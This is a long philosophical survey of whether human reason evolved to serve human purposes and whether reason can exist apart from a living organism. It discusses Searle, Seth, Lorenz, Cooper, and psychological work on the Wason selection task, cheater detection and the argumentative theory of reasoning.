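# Human reason as a product of evolution, and whether reason can exist apart from a living organism

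## Two claims about reason, and why one does not prove the other

Reason is the capacity to draw conclusions from considerations, to judge how well they support those conclusions, and to believe or act accordingly. Aristotle defined human beings as the animals that have it. Darwin's theory raised the question of how an animal came to have this capacity and what use it was. The digital computer raised the question of whether something that is not an animal could reason.

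Two claims recur in the answers. The evolutionary claim is that human reason evolved to serve the ends of human beings and fits those ends. The dependence claim is that reason can exist only as an activity of an organism, so a machine could not have it, however good its answers were. The evolutionary claim does not prove the dependence claim, although it is easy to infer that reason must be inseparable from life because it is a product of life. The dependence claim may still be true on other grounds.

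### The terms

In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) gives an everyday example of reasoning. Someone wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. They know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so they conclude that the streets are wet and choose suitable shoes. This reasoning is quick and takes little effort, but it is still something the person consciously does. Boghossian distinguishes it from automatic processing, such as detecting that one object is farther away than another.

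Intelligence is the broader capacity to solve problems and reach goals. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) gives the example of an ant that flexibly learns its way home through a desert. The ant arguably shows intelligence without needing to weigh evidence. Some writers ascribe intelligence to bacteria, others only to humans.

An organism is a living individual that builds and maintains itself and can die. A cut finger heals on its own, unlike a cut tyre, which a mechanic has to repair. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called the process by which a living system continually produces the parts that produce it autopoiesis. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger describes how this works in a cell. A cell needs a membrane with working transport proteins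 to keep its internal chemistry steady, and it uses that chemistry to make the membrane and the proteins.

A selected function is the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) uses the heart as an example. Pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, which helps to explain why there are hearts today, whereas the thumping sound contributed nothing. The article also raises the objection that my heart is supposed to pump my blood, but ancestral hearts pumped only my ancestors' blood, so the history seems to miss the goal. This objection has some force against anyone who treats a selected function as a present goal, and it is a good reason to keep functions and purposes apart.

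An intrinsic purpose is a thing's own goal, such as a dog's goal of staying alive. A derived purpose is one that a maker or user gives a thing, such as a kettle's purpose of boiling water. In *Organisms ≠ Machines*, Nicholson (2013) considers this the most important difference between organisms and machines, and illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps for the good of the elephant, while the pump in an air conditioner circulates coolant for the good of the owner. A creature can have both kinds of purpose, since a farmer's ox pulls the plough for the farmer and eats for itself. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise distinguishes organisms, which generate their own goals, from artificial systems, which get theirs from outside.

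### Pumping and health

A claim much like the evolutionary one is true of pumping. Pumping arose in living things, selection favoured it for what it did for them, and hearts fit the bodies they serve. Yet air conditioners contain pumps too, and a surgeon can implant a mechanical pump that does the work of a failing heart. So the fact that a capacity evolved to serve organisms does not prove that only organisms have it.

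A mechanical pump moves blood whichever theory of functions is right, but whether it has a heart's function depends on the theory. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* contrasts two leading ones. On the selected-effects account, a function is a causal role for which selection favoured a trait, so a steel pump with no ancestors has no such function. On the causal-role account, a function is any causal role that a part plays within a complex system, so the steel pump in a patient's chest has the same function as the heart it replaced.

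Health, by contrast, belongs only to organisms. A dialysis machine can help keep a patient healthy and a thermometer can register a fever, but neither can be healthy in the patient's place. A machine in good repair is fit for somebody's use, whereas health is a condition of the living thing itself. This has little to do with evolution. If the first cats had appeared by miracle, with no history of selection, some of them could still fall ill, and a machine still could not. So a property can be exclusive to organisms without having evolved to serve them, and a capacity that did evolve to serve them can also exist in other things.

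Much of reason looks more like pumping, which a machine can do, than like health, which only a living thing can have. A shopper and a till can add up the same bill and reach the same total, and both are right or wrong by the same standard. Hauser's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* argues that his calculator calculates, and calculating is a kind of thinking, so the calculator seems to think. Almost everyone rejects this conclusion, but Hauser found most of the objections poor. Standards strict enough to exclude the calculator tend to exclude people too, or else, like self-consciousness, can't be verified in anyone but oneself.

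The philosopher John Searle gave a blunter response in 1982, when he reviewed a book by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett for The New York Review of Books. He argued that a calculator displays 9 when someone presses "3 × 3 =" but has no idea that "3" means 3. Searle also took up a question from the book: "Is mentality like milk or like a song?" He thought it was like milk, which requires the right chemistry, rather than like a song, which many kinds of singers and instruments can perform. A computer simulation of lactation produces no milk, just as a simulated fire burns nothing down.

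Milk, unlike health, can exist without an organism, since a chemist who put the right molecules together would have milk without a cow. Searle accepted the corresponding point about minds. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) he wrote that he understands English because he is "a certain sort of organism", but he allowed that Martians made of different stuff might understand things too, and that an artefact which exactly duplicated the causes at work in a brain would duplicate the effects. He required the brain's causal powers, but not that the thing which has them build itself or be able to die. So Searle, the best-known opponent of the idea that a program could understand anything, did not hold the dependence claim in its strict form.

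Seth states in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that a computer simulation of something creates that thing only if the thing is itself a computation. This test bears on all these cases. A simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet, but a simulated addition is hard to tell from an addition. The test therefore narrows the question to whether reasoning is a computation, which the two sides dispute. Drawing a conclusion by rule seems to be a computation, or near enough. The comparison with health has some force for weighing a consideration as good support and believing what it supports, because there one can ask whether the calculator has anything at stake in getting the answer right.

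### What would carry the argument from origin to dependence

Arguing from the evolutionary claim to the dependence claim requires a further premise. At least three are worth considering, and they succeed or fail for different reasons.

Even if nothing counts as reasoning unless selection favoured it for that role, a machine without ancestors might still qualify, because selection need not involve reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) describes how philosophers have tried to account for the functions of things that arise within a single lifetime, such as newly acquired concepts and antibodies to new infections. On Justin Garson's account, things can get functions through "differential retention", in which some items persist and others disappear because of what they do, just as they get them through differential reproduction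 in the ordinary theory. If retention is enough, a machine may qualify too, provided that its training keeps the connections that work and weakens the ones that don't. The historical requirement would still exclude a machine that someone wired by hand, but the dependence claim needs to exclude much more than that.

Entanglement is a more biological candidate. Seth reports an argument by the philosopher Rosa Cao that mental functions, because they evolved, have come to depend on one another and on the body's chemistry. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's signalling molecules, diffuses freely across cell membranes, so silicon replacements for neurons would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Some neurons fire to protect themselves from damaging by-products of metabolism, so a perfect silicon substitute would need a metabolism too. Evolution is a premise of this argument, but the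 argument supports only the conclusion that nobody could replace a brain with silicon cell by cell and leave everything as it was. A mechanical heart pumps blood without being a cell-by-cell copy of a heart. To show that reasoning requires a living brain, one would also have to show that the entangled details matter to reasoning itself, and not only to the way humans do it. Seth finds the argument persuasive about consciousness, but grants that considerations of this kind do not disprove the opposing view.

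The remaining premise, which seems the most promising of the three, concerns norms. Anything that reasons must be able to go wrong, and perhaps something can go wrong by its own standards only if it has intrinsic purposes, so that things can turn out well or badly for it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues along these lines. On its account, observers assign computation to physical processes, and no intrinsic property of a symbol determines whether anyone has applied it correctly, whereas living organisation produces its own norms. If this is right, and only organisms have such an organisation, the dependence claim follows. The argument does not need the evolutionary claim, because the cats that appeared by miracle last Tuesday would have intrinsic purposes as surely as cats that evolved.

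### Three senses of "apart from the organism"

Some of the disagreement about whether reason can exist "apart from the organism" comes from the phrase, which covers three separations.

Reason might exist apart from the human species, for example in Searle's Martians or in an ape that weighed evidence. Neither claim rules this out, because the evolutionary claim is about human reason only, and Martians and apes are organisms.

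Reason might exist apart from any living body, in a computer or, as many theologians have believed, in God. Anyone who holds the dependence claim denies that this is possible, and the dispute over machines is about whether it is.

The product of reasoning can also exist apart from the act. A mathematician's written proof stays valid after its author has died. In a footnote in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) distinguishes two meanings of "inference". It can mean an argument, which is a set of propositions made up of premises and a conclusion, or it can mean reasoning, the psychological passage from one belief to another. Nobody can hold every step of a long proof in mind, so a mathematician writes the steps down and looks them over to help with the reasoning, which is still the mathematician's own.

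Everyone accepts that the products of reasoning can outlast the acts that produced them, and this is consistent with the dependence claim. The distinction between acts and products matters because products are the most visible thing machines supply. A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and often train further to solve problems and act. When such a model outputs a valid proof, the proof certainly exists, but people dispute whether any reasoning produced it.

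### Four positions

Since neither claim entails the other, a person can hold both, either one, or neither.

Dennett accepted that reason evolved but rejected the claim that it depends on a living organism. Nicholson cites him among those who see organisms as machines that natural selection engineered blindly, and the book that Searle reviewed presents the mind as "an abstract sort of thing" whose identity does not depend on any particular physical embodiment. For Dennett, evolution explains how reason arose but does not limit where else it can exist.

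Together, the two claims fit the school that builds on autopoiesis, which treats thinking as one of the ways an organism maintains itself. Jaeger currently defends the school's view of machines, arguing that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and will not become so. The fit is imperfect because some members of the school are wary of explaining capacities by what selection favoured.

Some philosophers in Aristotle's tradition come closest to holding the dependence claim without the evolutionary one. They understand a creature's capacities through its life form, meaning the way of living characteristic of its kind. They do not deny that humans evolved, but they reject the idea that reason is a tool for ends humans would have had anyway, because they think having reason changes those ends.

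Descartes placed reason in an immaterial mind that needs no body, which is hard to reconcile with either claim. He died two centuries before Darwin published, so he was not rejecting a theory of selection. He also denied that a machine could reason. Someone can therefore reject the dependence claim and still deny that machines can reason, for reasons unrelated to life.

### Reason and consciousness

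Whether machines could be conscious is a separate question, though the two are often confused. For Seth, intelligence is about what a system can do, and includes reasoning, planning and competence with language. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Seth defends the thesis that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. This has the same form as the dependence claim, but he makes no such claim about intelligence. In the 2026 essay, he calls present AI systems "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways", but doubts that they are conscious.

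An argument that machines feel nothing therefore shows that they cannot reason only if reasoning requires feeling, as some defenders of the dependence claim think. Seth allows that consciousness might turn out to be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. In his example, however, feeling depends on reasoning. To feel regret rather than just disappointment, a creature plausibly has to be able to reason about the consequences of its actions and choose between plans.

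## The case that reason is an instrument of human life

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer made the evolutionary claim in *The Principles of Psychology* in 1855, four years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Spencer defined life as "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations", and he thought mind was the same kind of adjustment. A plant adjusts to the light and water that reach it. An animal with eyes can adjust to a predator that is still far off, and a farmer who stores grain in autumn adjusts to the coming winter. On this view, reasoning lets a creature adjust to things that are more distant, more complicated and further in the future.

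William James replied in 1878, in *Remarks on Spencer's definition of mind as correspondence*. He argued that foolish thoughts are responses to the surroundings as much as sensible ones are, so Spencer's formula can't distinguish good thinking from bad unless he adds that good thinking helps the thinker survive. But nothing in the physical facts about a creature and its surroundings makes survival the right result. Survival is a standard only for a creature that already has an interest in surviving, and people have other interests too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William James*, James thought Spencer had read his own preferences into the facts he claimed to describe. The other interests James listed included play, art, friendship and religious feeling, and he thought mere existence would be intolerable without at least some of them.

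Spencer could answer that these interests evolved too, because creatures that had them did better. That may well be so, but it would explain why people love music without making survival their goal when they listen to it. James's point is compatible with the evolutionary claim, but it means that we cannot determine what counts as reasoning well from the history of selection alone.

### Thinking in order to act

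John Dewey, a pragmatist like James, kept the idea of adjustment but looked at single episodes of thinking. In *How We Think* (1910) he argued that people start to reflect when something interrupts what they are doing, as when a traveller comes to an unfamiliar fork in the road. He divided the process into five steps. A person feels a difficulty, works out what it is, thinks of a possible solution, reasons out what would follow if the solution were right, and then looks or experiments to see whether it does.

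Dewey describes a long white pole with a gilded ball at its tip, which stuck out almost horizontally from the ferry he took every day. He first took it for a flagpole, but it had no rope or pulley, and the boat flew its flags elsewhere. He then considered whether it was an ornament, but tugboats carried the same kind of pole. He concluded that it showed the pilot which way the boat was pointing, since the pilot could see it easily and would need some such guide. Dewey was a passenger with no practical use for the answer, and if his curiosity counts as a problem in action, the term covers almost anything. It is safer to say that people use the same procedure for idle questions as for practical ones, and that they probably have it because of the practical ones.

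Henri Bergson drew a more drastic conclusion from the link between thinking and acting. Early in *Creative Evolution* (1907), he calls the faculty of understanding "an appendage of the faculty of acting". Human action depends above all on making tools, and toolmakers work mostly on solid objects, which stay put, keep their shape and can be cut into parts. Bergson thought that human concepts were modelled on these objects. Concepts have sharp outlines, stay the same while we use them, and can be combined and taken apart. He used this similarity to explain why the intellect does so well in geometry.

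Bergson inferred that the intellect has a poor grasp of life and change. A living thing grows continuously, without dividing into separate states, but the intellect can only take snapshots and string them together. He compared this to the cinema. No single frame in a film of a galloping horse contains any movement, so the projector has to supply it. He thought people need intuition, a faculty closer to instinct, to understand life from within. He thought the intellect does grasp unliving matter, so he was not a sceptic about physics.

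The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. A tool made for one job can often do others, so even if the intellect was formed for handling solids, it might still be able to understand growth. Biologists have since learned an enormous amount about heredity and development by breaking cells down into molecules, the method Bergson thought least suited to life. He could reply that they have explained the machinery and missed the living process, but then it is hard to say what evidence could count against him.

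### Lorenz's reading of Kant

In *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz used evolution to reinterpret Kant's claim that some forms of thought are a priori, meaning prior to experience. Kant had argued that people do not learn from experience that things are in space or that events have causes, because nobody could have organised experience without already thinking in terms of space and cause. He concluded that these forms of thought apply to the world as it appears to us and reveal nothing about things as they are in themselves.

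Lorenz accepted that the individual brings these forms of thought to experience, and he thought Hume was wrong to derive everything in the mind from the senses. But Kant, like Hume, had assumed that thought could come to match reality only by learning from it. On that assumption, it seems that forms of thought that come before all learning can have nothing to do with how things really are.

The match could also arise through adaptation. A horse's hoof suits the ground of the steppe before the foal is born, and a fish's fin suits water before the fish hatches. These fits are neither learned nor coincidental, and the fin does not give the water its properties. The human nervous system also evolved over a long history of dealing with real surroundings, so Lorenz concluded that its ways of ordering experience fit the world for the same reason. In his view, individuals have these ways of ordering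 experience before they experience anything because the species acquired them through adaptation.

Spencer had said something similar, but he thought children inherited the effects of what their ancestors had learned. Lorenz rejected this idea, which biologists associate with Lamarck. Fins suit water because fish with better fins left more descendants, not because ancestral fish passed on what they had learned about water.

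Lorenz called the forms of thought "inherited working hypotheses". They are only as good as survival required, so they can fail under closer examination, as a newspaper photograph dissolves into dots under a magnifying glass. He thought they already failed in atomic physics, where ordinary ideas of space and causation break down. Bergson also held that the intellect's origin limits it, but he thought it was well suited to unliving matter, which is where Lorenz saw it failing. Their disagreement suggests that we can't reliably predict where a faculty will fail from knowing roughly what it evolved for.

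Lorenz drew his evidence from other animals. A water shrew learns a route by rote, sniffing and feeling its way until it can run the whole route at speed. It cannot run the route backwards without learning it afresh. If someone removes an obstacle that the shrew is used to jumping, it loses its place and goes back to find it. Even where two loops of its path almost touch, the shrew never cuts across from one to the other, whereas a rat soon would. Lorenz concluded that shrews, rats and humans have different equipment for dealing with the same real space, and that their partial agreement is evidence that this space exists, just as a judge trusts independent witnesses whose stories broadly match.

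Lorenz was less persuasive about arithmetic. He argued that two apples and two apples only approximately make four, because no two apples are equal. But four unequal apples are still four apples. He also imagined a mind that judged quantities by intensity, as someone might estimate the water in a rubber balloon from its tension. This mind would have no use for "two times two equals four", but that means it would lack arithmetic, not that it would have a different arithmetic with another answer.

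A follower of Kant can also object that Lorenz assumed space, time and causation when he described hooves adapting to steppes, so his account cannot show that we are entitled to use those ideas. This seems right, and it matters if the aim is to justify human reason from scratch. But the evolutionary claim is about where reason came from and what it fits, so the objection does not refute it.

### Trial and error, in the world and in the head

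Donald Campbell, the American psychologist who edited the English translation of Lorenz's essay, proposed a mechanism that covers both physical traits, such as hooves, and ideas, such as hypotheses. His 1974 essay "Evolutionary Epistemology" gave the field its name. Campbell argued that any gain in knowledge requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, the variations are "blind" in that they are produced without foreknowledge of which will work. They need not be random or equally likely.

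The scheme extends to reason through what Campbell called vicarious selection, in which a low-risk trial replaces a dangerous one. A single-celled animal finds food by moving about blindly until it reaches some. An animal with eyes can rule out a route over a cliff without falling off it. A person can also rule out a plan by imagining what would go wrong, using knowledge from earlier trials. On this account, reasoning is useful because it lets people reject a bad idea before acting on it kills them.

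People rarely solve problems by trying things blindly. A plumber looking for a leak, for example, starts with the joints. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which follows Campbell, argues that the plumber's expectations result from earlier successes and failures, and that all such guidance eventually goes back to unguided trials.

But if every apparent insight counts as the legacy of some earlier blind trial, it is hard to see what could refute the theory. *Universal Selection Theory* concedes that the theory is true by definition when stated in some ways, but argues that this does not make it false and that it can be stated in a more testable form. Nobody can trace most human ideas back far enough to test Campbell's claim that all genuine increases in knowledge depend on blind trial and selection. The theory works better as a framework for asking how a capacity arose than as a finding about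 every thought.

### Deriving logic from survival

William Cooper makes the most ambitious version of the evolutionary claim in *The Evolution of Reason* (2001), where he argues that the laws of logic follow from the laws of evolution. Most people who think reason evolved suppose that the rules of logic were there already and that animals gradually got better at following them. In the opening chapter, *The Biology of Logic*, Cooper suspects that they have this backwards, as Ptolemy did when he put the earth at the centre of the heavens. Explaining how birds fly takes a theory of aerodynamics as well as a theory of how wings evolved, but on Cooper's account, explaining reason takes no separate theory of logic alongside the evolutionary one.

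He tries to show this by a chain of derivations. From evolutionary theory he derives a theory of life-history strategies, the ways a kind of organism can grow, behave and reproduce. From there he derives the theory of rational decision, then probability, then deductive logic and finally mathematics.

The philosopher David Miller illustrates the crucial step with an example in *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process* (2009). Some animals in a population have shells, and any animal that a predator detects either digs or runs. If predators detect a proportion *p* of the shelled animals and kill a proportion *x* of the detected ones that dig, a proportion 1 − *px* of the shelled diggers survives. If predators detect a proportion *q* of the animals without shells and kill a proportion *w* of the detected ones that run, a proportion 1 − *qw* of the unshelled runners survives.

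In an invented example, if *p* is 0.3 and *x* is 0.2, 94 in every 100 shelled diggers survive. If *q* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.5, 70 in every 100 unshelled runners survive. If the two types start equally common and the survivors breed equally well, shelled diggers will outnumber unshelled runners by about nineteen to one after ten generations.

A smuggler must choose between a speedboat and a fishing dinghy, and will have to bluff or flee if the coastguard becomes suspicious. The same tree of possibilities describes this choice, and the same sums find the best option if the value of each outcome to the smuggler replaces the animals' reproductive success. According to decision theory, the smuggler should maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Cooper proposes that as life became more complicated, selection favoured individuals that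 could work through such trees for themselves.

The next step relies on a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. If someone's preferences among options are consistent in certain ways, there is exactly one set of probabilities that, together with a scale of values, makes the option they prefer always the one with the higher expected utility. A person's probabilities can therefore be worked out from their choices. Cooper then defines deduction in terms of probability. A conclusion follows from premises if making the premises close enough to certain can make the conclusion as close to certain as you like. For example, someone who is 99% sure that it rained, and 99% sure that either it did not rain or the streets are wet, must be at least 98% sure that the streets are wet.

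Miller objects to nearly every link. The derivation of deductive logic looks circular to him, because the usual axioms of probability already assume elementary logic. Under these axioms, for example, a statement and its double negation have the same probability because logically equivalent statements are interchangeable. This is awkward for Cooper, who warns in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Life-History Strategy Theory* against letting logic in by "the back door". Miller grants that other axioms for probability avoid the assumption, but someone would have to prove a version of Savage's theorem for them. He adds that the derivation of mathematics needs axioms that even Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead could not easily regard as logic, such as the axiom that there are infinitely many things.

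Miller's main complaint, about the animals and the smuggler, is that humans cannot analyse a whole decision, at least not by calculating with subjective probabilities. Cooper admits that this ability would hardly seem a serious evolutionary possibility if humans did not already have it. Miller thinks people instead guess at the best course, look for mistakes and try again, and that logic helps because a false conclusion exposes a false premise. *Reducing logic* (2004) objects to an earlier step, arguing that the "strategies" belong to our descriptions of life histories and not to evolution itself.

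These objections seem to defeat the claim that logic is nothing more than biology. They do not affect the weaker conclusion that in simple cases natural selection favours the behaviour a sensible decision-maker would choose. That conclusion helps to explain why creatures might evolve to reason, but not why valid arguments are valid.

Cooper himself pointed out exceptions to even the weaker conclusion. *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989) reports that the fittest behaviour in evolutionary models does not always obey the standard rules of rational choice. Suppose snow falls in seven winters out of ten, and predators kill every animal whose coat is the wrong colour. Each animal has the best chance of surviving if it grows a white coat, but a lineage in which every animal does so will die out in the first winter without snow. A lineage whose members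 turn white or brown at random loses about half its members every winter, but can last indefinitely if the survivors breed fast enough. In *Radical Reductionism in Logic*, Cooper accepts that some evolutionary models lead to nonclassical logics and treats this as a challenge to classical logic, though it could equally be a reason to doubt that evolution sets the standard.

### Whose purposes?

In this example, what is best for the animal is not best for its lineage, so it is unclear which a well-adapted mind would serve. The phrase "human purposes" is ambiguous in the same way. Lorenz wrote of structures that preserve the species, but biologists now generally doubt that selection favours traits because they are good for a species. It favours traits that lead to more copies of the genes behind them, and these traits often, but not always, help the individual.

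The psychologist Keith Stanovich examined this conflict in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He borrowed Richard Dawkins's idea that genes are replicators and organisms are the vehicles that carry them. As Prospect's *What drives the human* explains, Stanovich distinguished evolutionary rationality, which is acting in ways that get one's genes copied, from instrumental rationality, which is acting in ways that achieve one's own goals. The two often coincide, because an organism usually has to stay alive to do either. Progress Focused's *Our rebellion against our genes* (2016) gives contraception as an example of the two in conflict. A couple who use it may get exactly what they want without passing on their genes, and few people would call that a failure of reasoning.

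People also discover such conflicts by reasoning. Stanovich used a common distinction in psychology between System 1, which responds quickly and automatically, and System 2, which is slower and can override those responses. Metapsychology's review of *The Robot’s Rebellion* describes someone who wants another piece of chocolate cake and asks whether they want to want it. People can ask the same question about goals they pick up from their culture, some of which may be widespread only because they spread easily.

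Over and Evans (2001), in *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, asked Stanovich and his colleague Richard West how System 2 could be an adaptation if it mainly serves the person. Stanovich answers that the environment was too varied for genes to specify the right response to everything, so selection favoured a general ability to pursue goals. The ability spread as long as people's goals usually led to children. But it can also serve goals that do not, which is how people came to have aims that conflict with their genes' replication. This answer is plausible, and it explains how a capacity can have evolved because it helped people reproduce without having reproduction as its purpose.

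Reasoning that serves an individual can harm the group. IAI's *The selfish myth driving modern economics* gives the example of a student who does none of the work on a group project and still gets an A. All the students do better if everyone contributes, but each does best by leaving the work to the others. The article argues that hunting and defending territory posed such problems so often that selection would have favoured psychological adaptations for solving them. Campbell applied blind variation and selective retention to societies as well as organisms, and thought that moral traditions evolved partly to restrain the selfishness that biological evolution had left in people.

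The evolutionary claim is most defensible in a modest form. Selection favoured reason because it helped our ancestors get what they wanted, at a time when getting it tended to leave them with more descendants. This does not guarantee that reason now serves anyone's genes or the group. It is also compatible with James's view, since people judge their own thinking by the aims they actually have.

### Could reason be a by-product?

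All of this assumes that selection favoured reason because it did something useful. But many traits, like the thump of the heart, are side effects of other traits. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared such traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces that appear whenever builders set a dome on arches. Artists may decorate the spaces, but nobody built the arches to provide them. Reason might likewise be a side effect of language, or of a large brain that evolved for other purposes.

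Advanced mathematics must be something like a by-product of abilities that evolved for other tasks. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, noticed that people whose way of life had never involved higher mathematics could still learn it. He concluded that natural selection could not have produced the human mind. Stephen Jay Gould argued instead that a brain which evolved for some tasks can do many others.

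Everyday reasoning is harder to explain as a side effect of other abilities. A person tracking an animal by its footprints has to remember relevant facts, keep several possibilities in mind, resist the first idea that occurs to them and notice when the evidence points elsewhere. Side effects rarely have so many parts that work so well together. The human brain also makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, so selection would tend to remove abilities that used a lot of energy and brought no benefit. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the brain's other benefits might outweigh its energy use, and reasoning might add little to that use.

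A better reply to the by-product objection is that a trait can begin as a by-product and later come under selection. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any of them fly, and selection later reshaped feathers for flight. If reasoning first appeared as a side effect of language, people who reasoned a little better could still have left more descendants, and selection would then have improved it. The objection therefore weakens a claim about how reason began more than the claim that it fits human ends.

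The reply does not establish what selection favoured reasoning for. Some apparent errors of reasoning may simply be errors. In a review of Stanovich's book, the psychologist Susan Blackmore reports his complaint that evolutionary psychologists often treat apparent errors as adaptations to ancestral conditions. Experiments can help determine whether selection favoured reasoning for making private decisions or for arguing with other people.

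## What experiments show about the purposes of human reasoning

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied what people reason about well and badly, and some have tried to infer from the results what reasoning evolved for. Much of this work uses the selection task, a puzzle that the English psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Researchers now also give it to language models.

Four cards on a table show E, K, 2 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The puzzle is to choose exactly the cards someone would have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

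The answer is E and 7. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. The E might have an odd number on the back, and the 7 might have a vowel. The K can't break a rule about vowels, and neither can the 2, because consonants may have even numbers too.

Most people choose E and 2, or E alone. In *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (1995), Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto put the share who choose correctly at about 10%. They also show that the usual mistake is less serious than it sounds. Suppose the E and the 7 each have a 50% chance of breaking the rule. Someone who judges the rule by the E alone will be wrong only if the E follows the rule and the 7 breaks it, which happens one time in four. This shortcut works even better outside the laboratory. To check whether all ravens are black, it makes more sense to look at ravens than at everything that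 isn't black. So the task shows that people don't automatically make the logically correct choice, but it is poor evidence that they are bad at testing ideas.

### Catching cheats

People do much better on some versions of the task. In one from 1982, participants imagine being a police officer in a bar, checking the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Four cards, one for each customer, show "beer", "Coke", "16" and "22". Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the problem has the same form as the one with letters and numbers. The obvious explanation was that students know about underage drinking and can easily think of someone breaking the rule.

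The American psychologist Leda Cosmides offered an evolutionary explanation in *The logic of social exchange* (1989). Few species trade favours, and the practice can evolve only if the animals can detect cheats, who take a benefit without giving anything in return. Otherwise the cheats do better than everyone else. Cosmides therefore expected natural selection to have given humans a specialised procedure for exchanges, which would direct their attention to anyone who has taken the benefit (the beer drinker in the bar) and anyone who has not met the requirement for it (the 16-year-old).

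To rule out familiarity, she invented cultures with rules that no student could have met before. One rule was that any man who eats cassava root must have a facial tattoo. In one story, cassava root was a prized aphrodisiac, and men had to earn the right to eat it by getting a tattoo. In another, the same rule only described what men ate. Tattooed men lived in a different place from men without tattoos, and perhaps everyone ate whatever was easiest to find.

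The first two experiments each had 24 Harvard undergraduates. In the first, 75% made the logically correct choice when the rule described an exchange. Far fewer did so when the rule was only a description; in the second experiment, 25% chose correctly.

Cosmides also reversed the rule to read "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The logically correct choice is now to check the man with the tattoo and the man who isn't eating cassava. Someone looking for cheats would still check the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, which is logically wrong. Cosmides designed eight tests to distinguish her theory from its rivals, some with reversed rules like this one, and reported that all eight supported it. She concluded that people who solve the exchange problems are looking for cheats and only appear to be following logic. If she was right, human reasoning is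 at least partly a collection of special-purpose abilities, each shaped by natural selection for its own function.

Sperber and his colleagues thought the task was measuring how people interpret the rule. On their account, most people work out what the rule is meant to tell them, as they would with any remark, and choose the cards that seem relevant to it, without reasoning about the cards at all. If the context makes exceptions to the rule interesting, people look for exceptions, whatever the rule is about.

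Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, gave participants a story about an imaginary country called Bagurstan. Its prince has abolished unemployment benefit and the minimum wage, and he boasts that everyone of working age has a job. Participants had to choose which citizens' records would test the boast. No one in the story cheats by taking something without giving what is owed in return, yet 70% chose correctly. When the prince said instead that everyone over 65 was without a job, only 25% did. "Unemployed" is a familiar category, and unemployed people are the ones who would disprove the first boast, whereas few people have a ready category for pensioners who still work.

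Sperber and Girotto also describe an experiment about a rule that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When participants had to check whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed the rule, 62% chose correctly. In another version, participants were told that the rule was no longer in force and asked whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway. Only 15% made the logically correct choice, while 71% chose the traveller to East Africa and the vaccinated client. The latter choice is a sensible way to look for people who had an unnecessary injection, so participants seem to have been responding to the point of the question as they understood it.

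Cosmides and her colleagues Laurence Fiddick and John Tooby replied that when a general process and a specialised one both apply, the specialised one should take over. Judgements of relevance could then explain the result with the prince, and cheater detection the result with the cassava root. That is possible, but then success with the cassava root can't show which process produced it. Sperber and Girotto conclude that nobody has yet tested Cosmides's hypothesis, because the selection task can't test it, and this seems fair. Cosmides pointed out that her experiments did not test how cheater detection develops. Children have many opportunities to learn about cheating from other children.

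### Reasoning as argument

The story about Bagurstan also contains a claim that people have reason to doubt. Sperber later developed a theory with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier in which doubting other people's claims is central to the purpose of reasoning. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they distinguish reasoning from automatic inference, as Boghossian does, and add that people who reason are aware of a reason for their conclusion. They argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments and evaluate those of others.

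The argumentative theory of reasoning starts from the problem that listeners need to learn from others but are easy to exploit if they believe everything they hear. Trust solves part of this problem, but people often have something useful to tell listeners who don't trust them enough to take their word for it. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin just tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working that morning, she will probably change her plans. Martin gets his message across and Sarah avoids a wasted journey, so the ability to give and assess reasons benefits them both.

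Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning has other uses. They compare it to the human foot, which people use for both walking and running but whose flat-soled posture is better suited to walking. They similarly try to identify the main function of reasoning from how it works.

Mercier derives several predictions. People who are trying to convince someone have little use for arguments against their own position, so they should mostly find arguments for it. They should also be satisfied with fairly weak arguments, because they can't easily guess which of many possible objections the listener will raise, and it takes less effort to offer a simple argument and improve it if the listener objects. Listeners, however, risk being misled if they accept a bad argument and missing something useful if they reject a good one. People should therefore be more careful with other people's arguments than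 with their own, especially when they disagree with the conclusion. It follows that groups whose members disagree, but want the right answer, should reason better than individuals.

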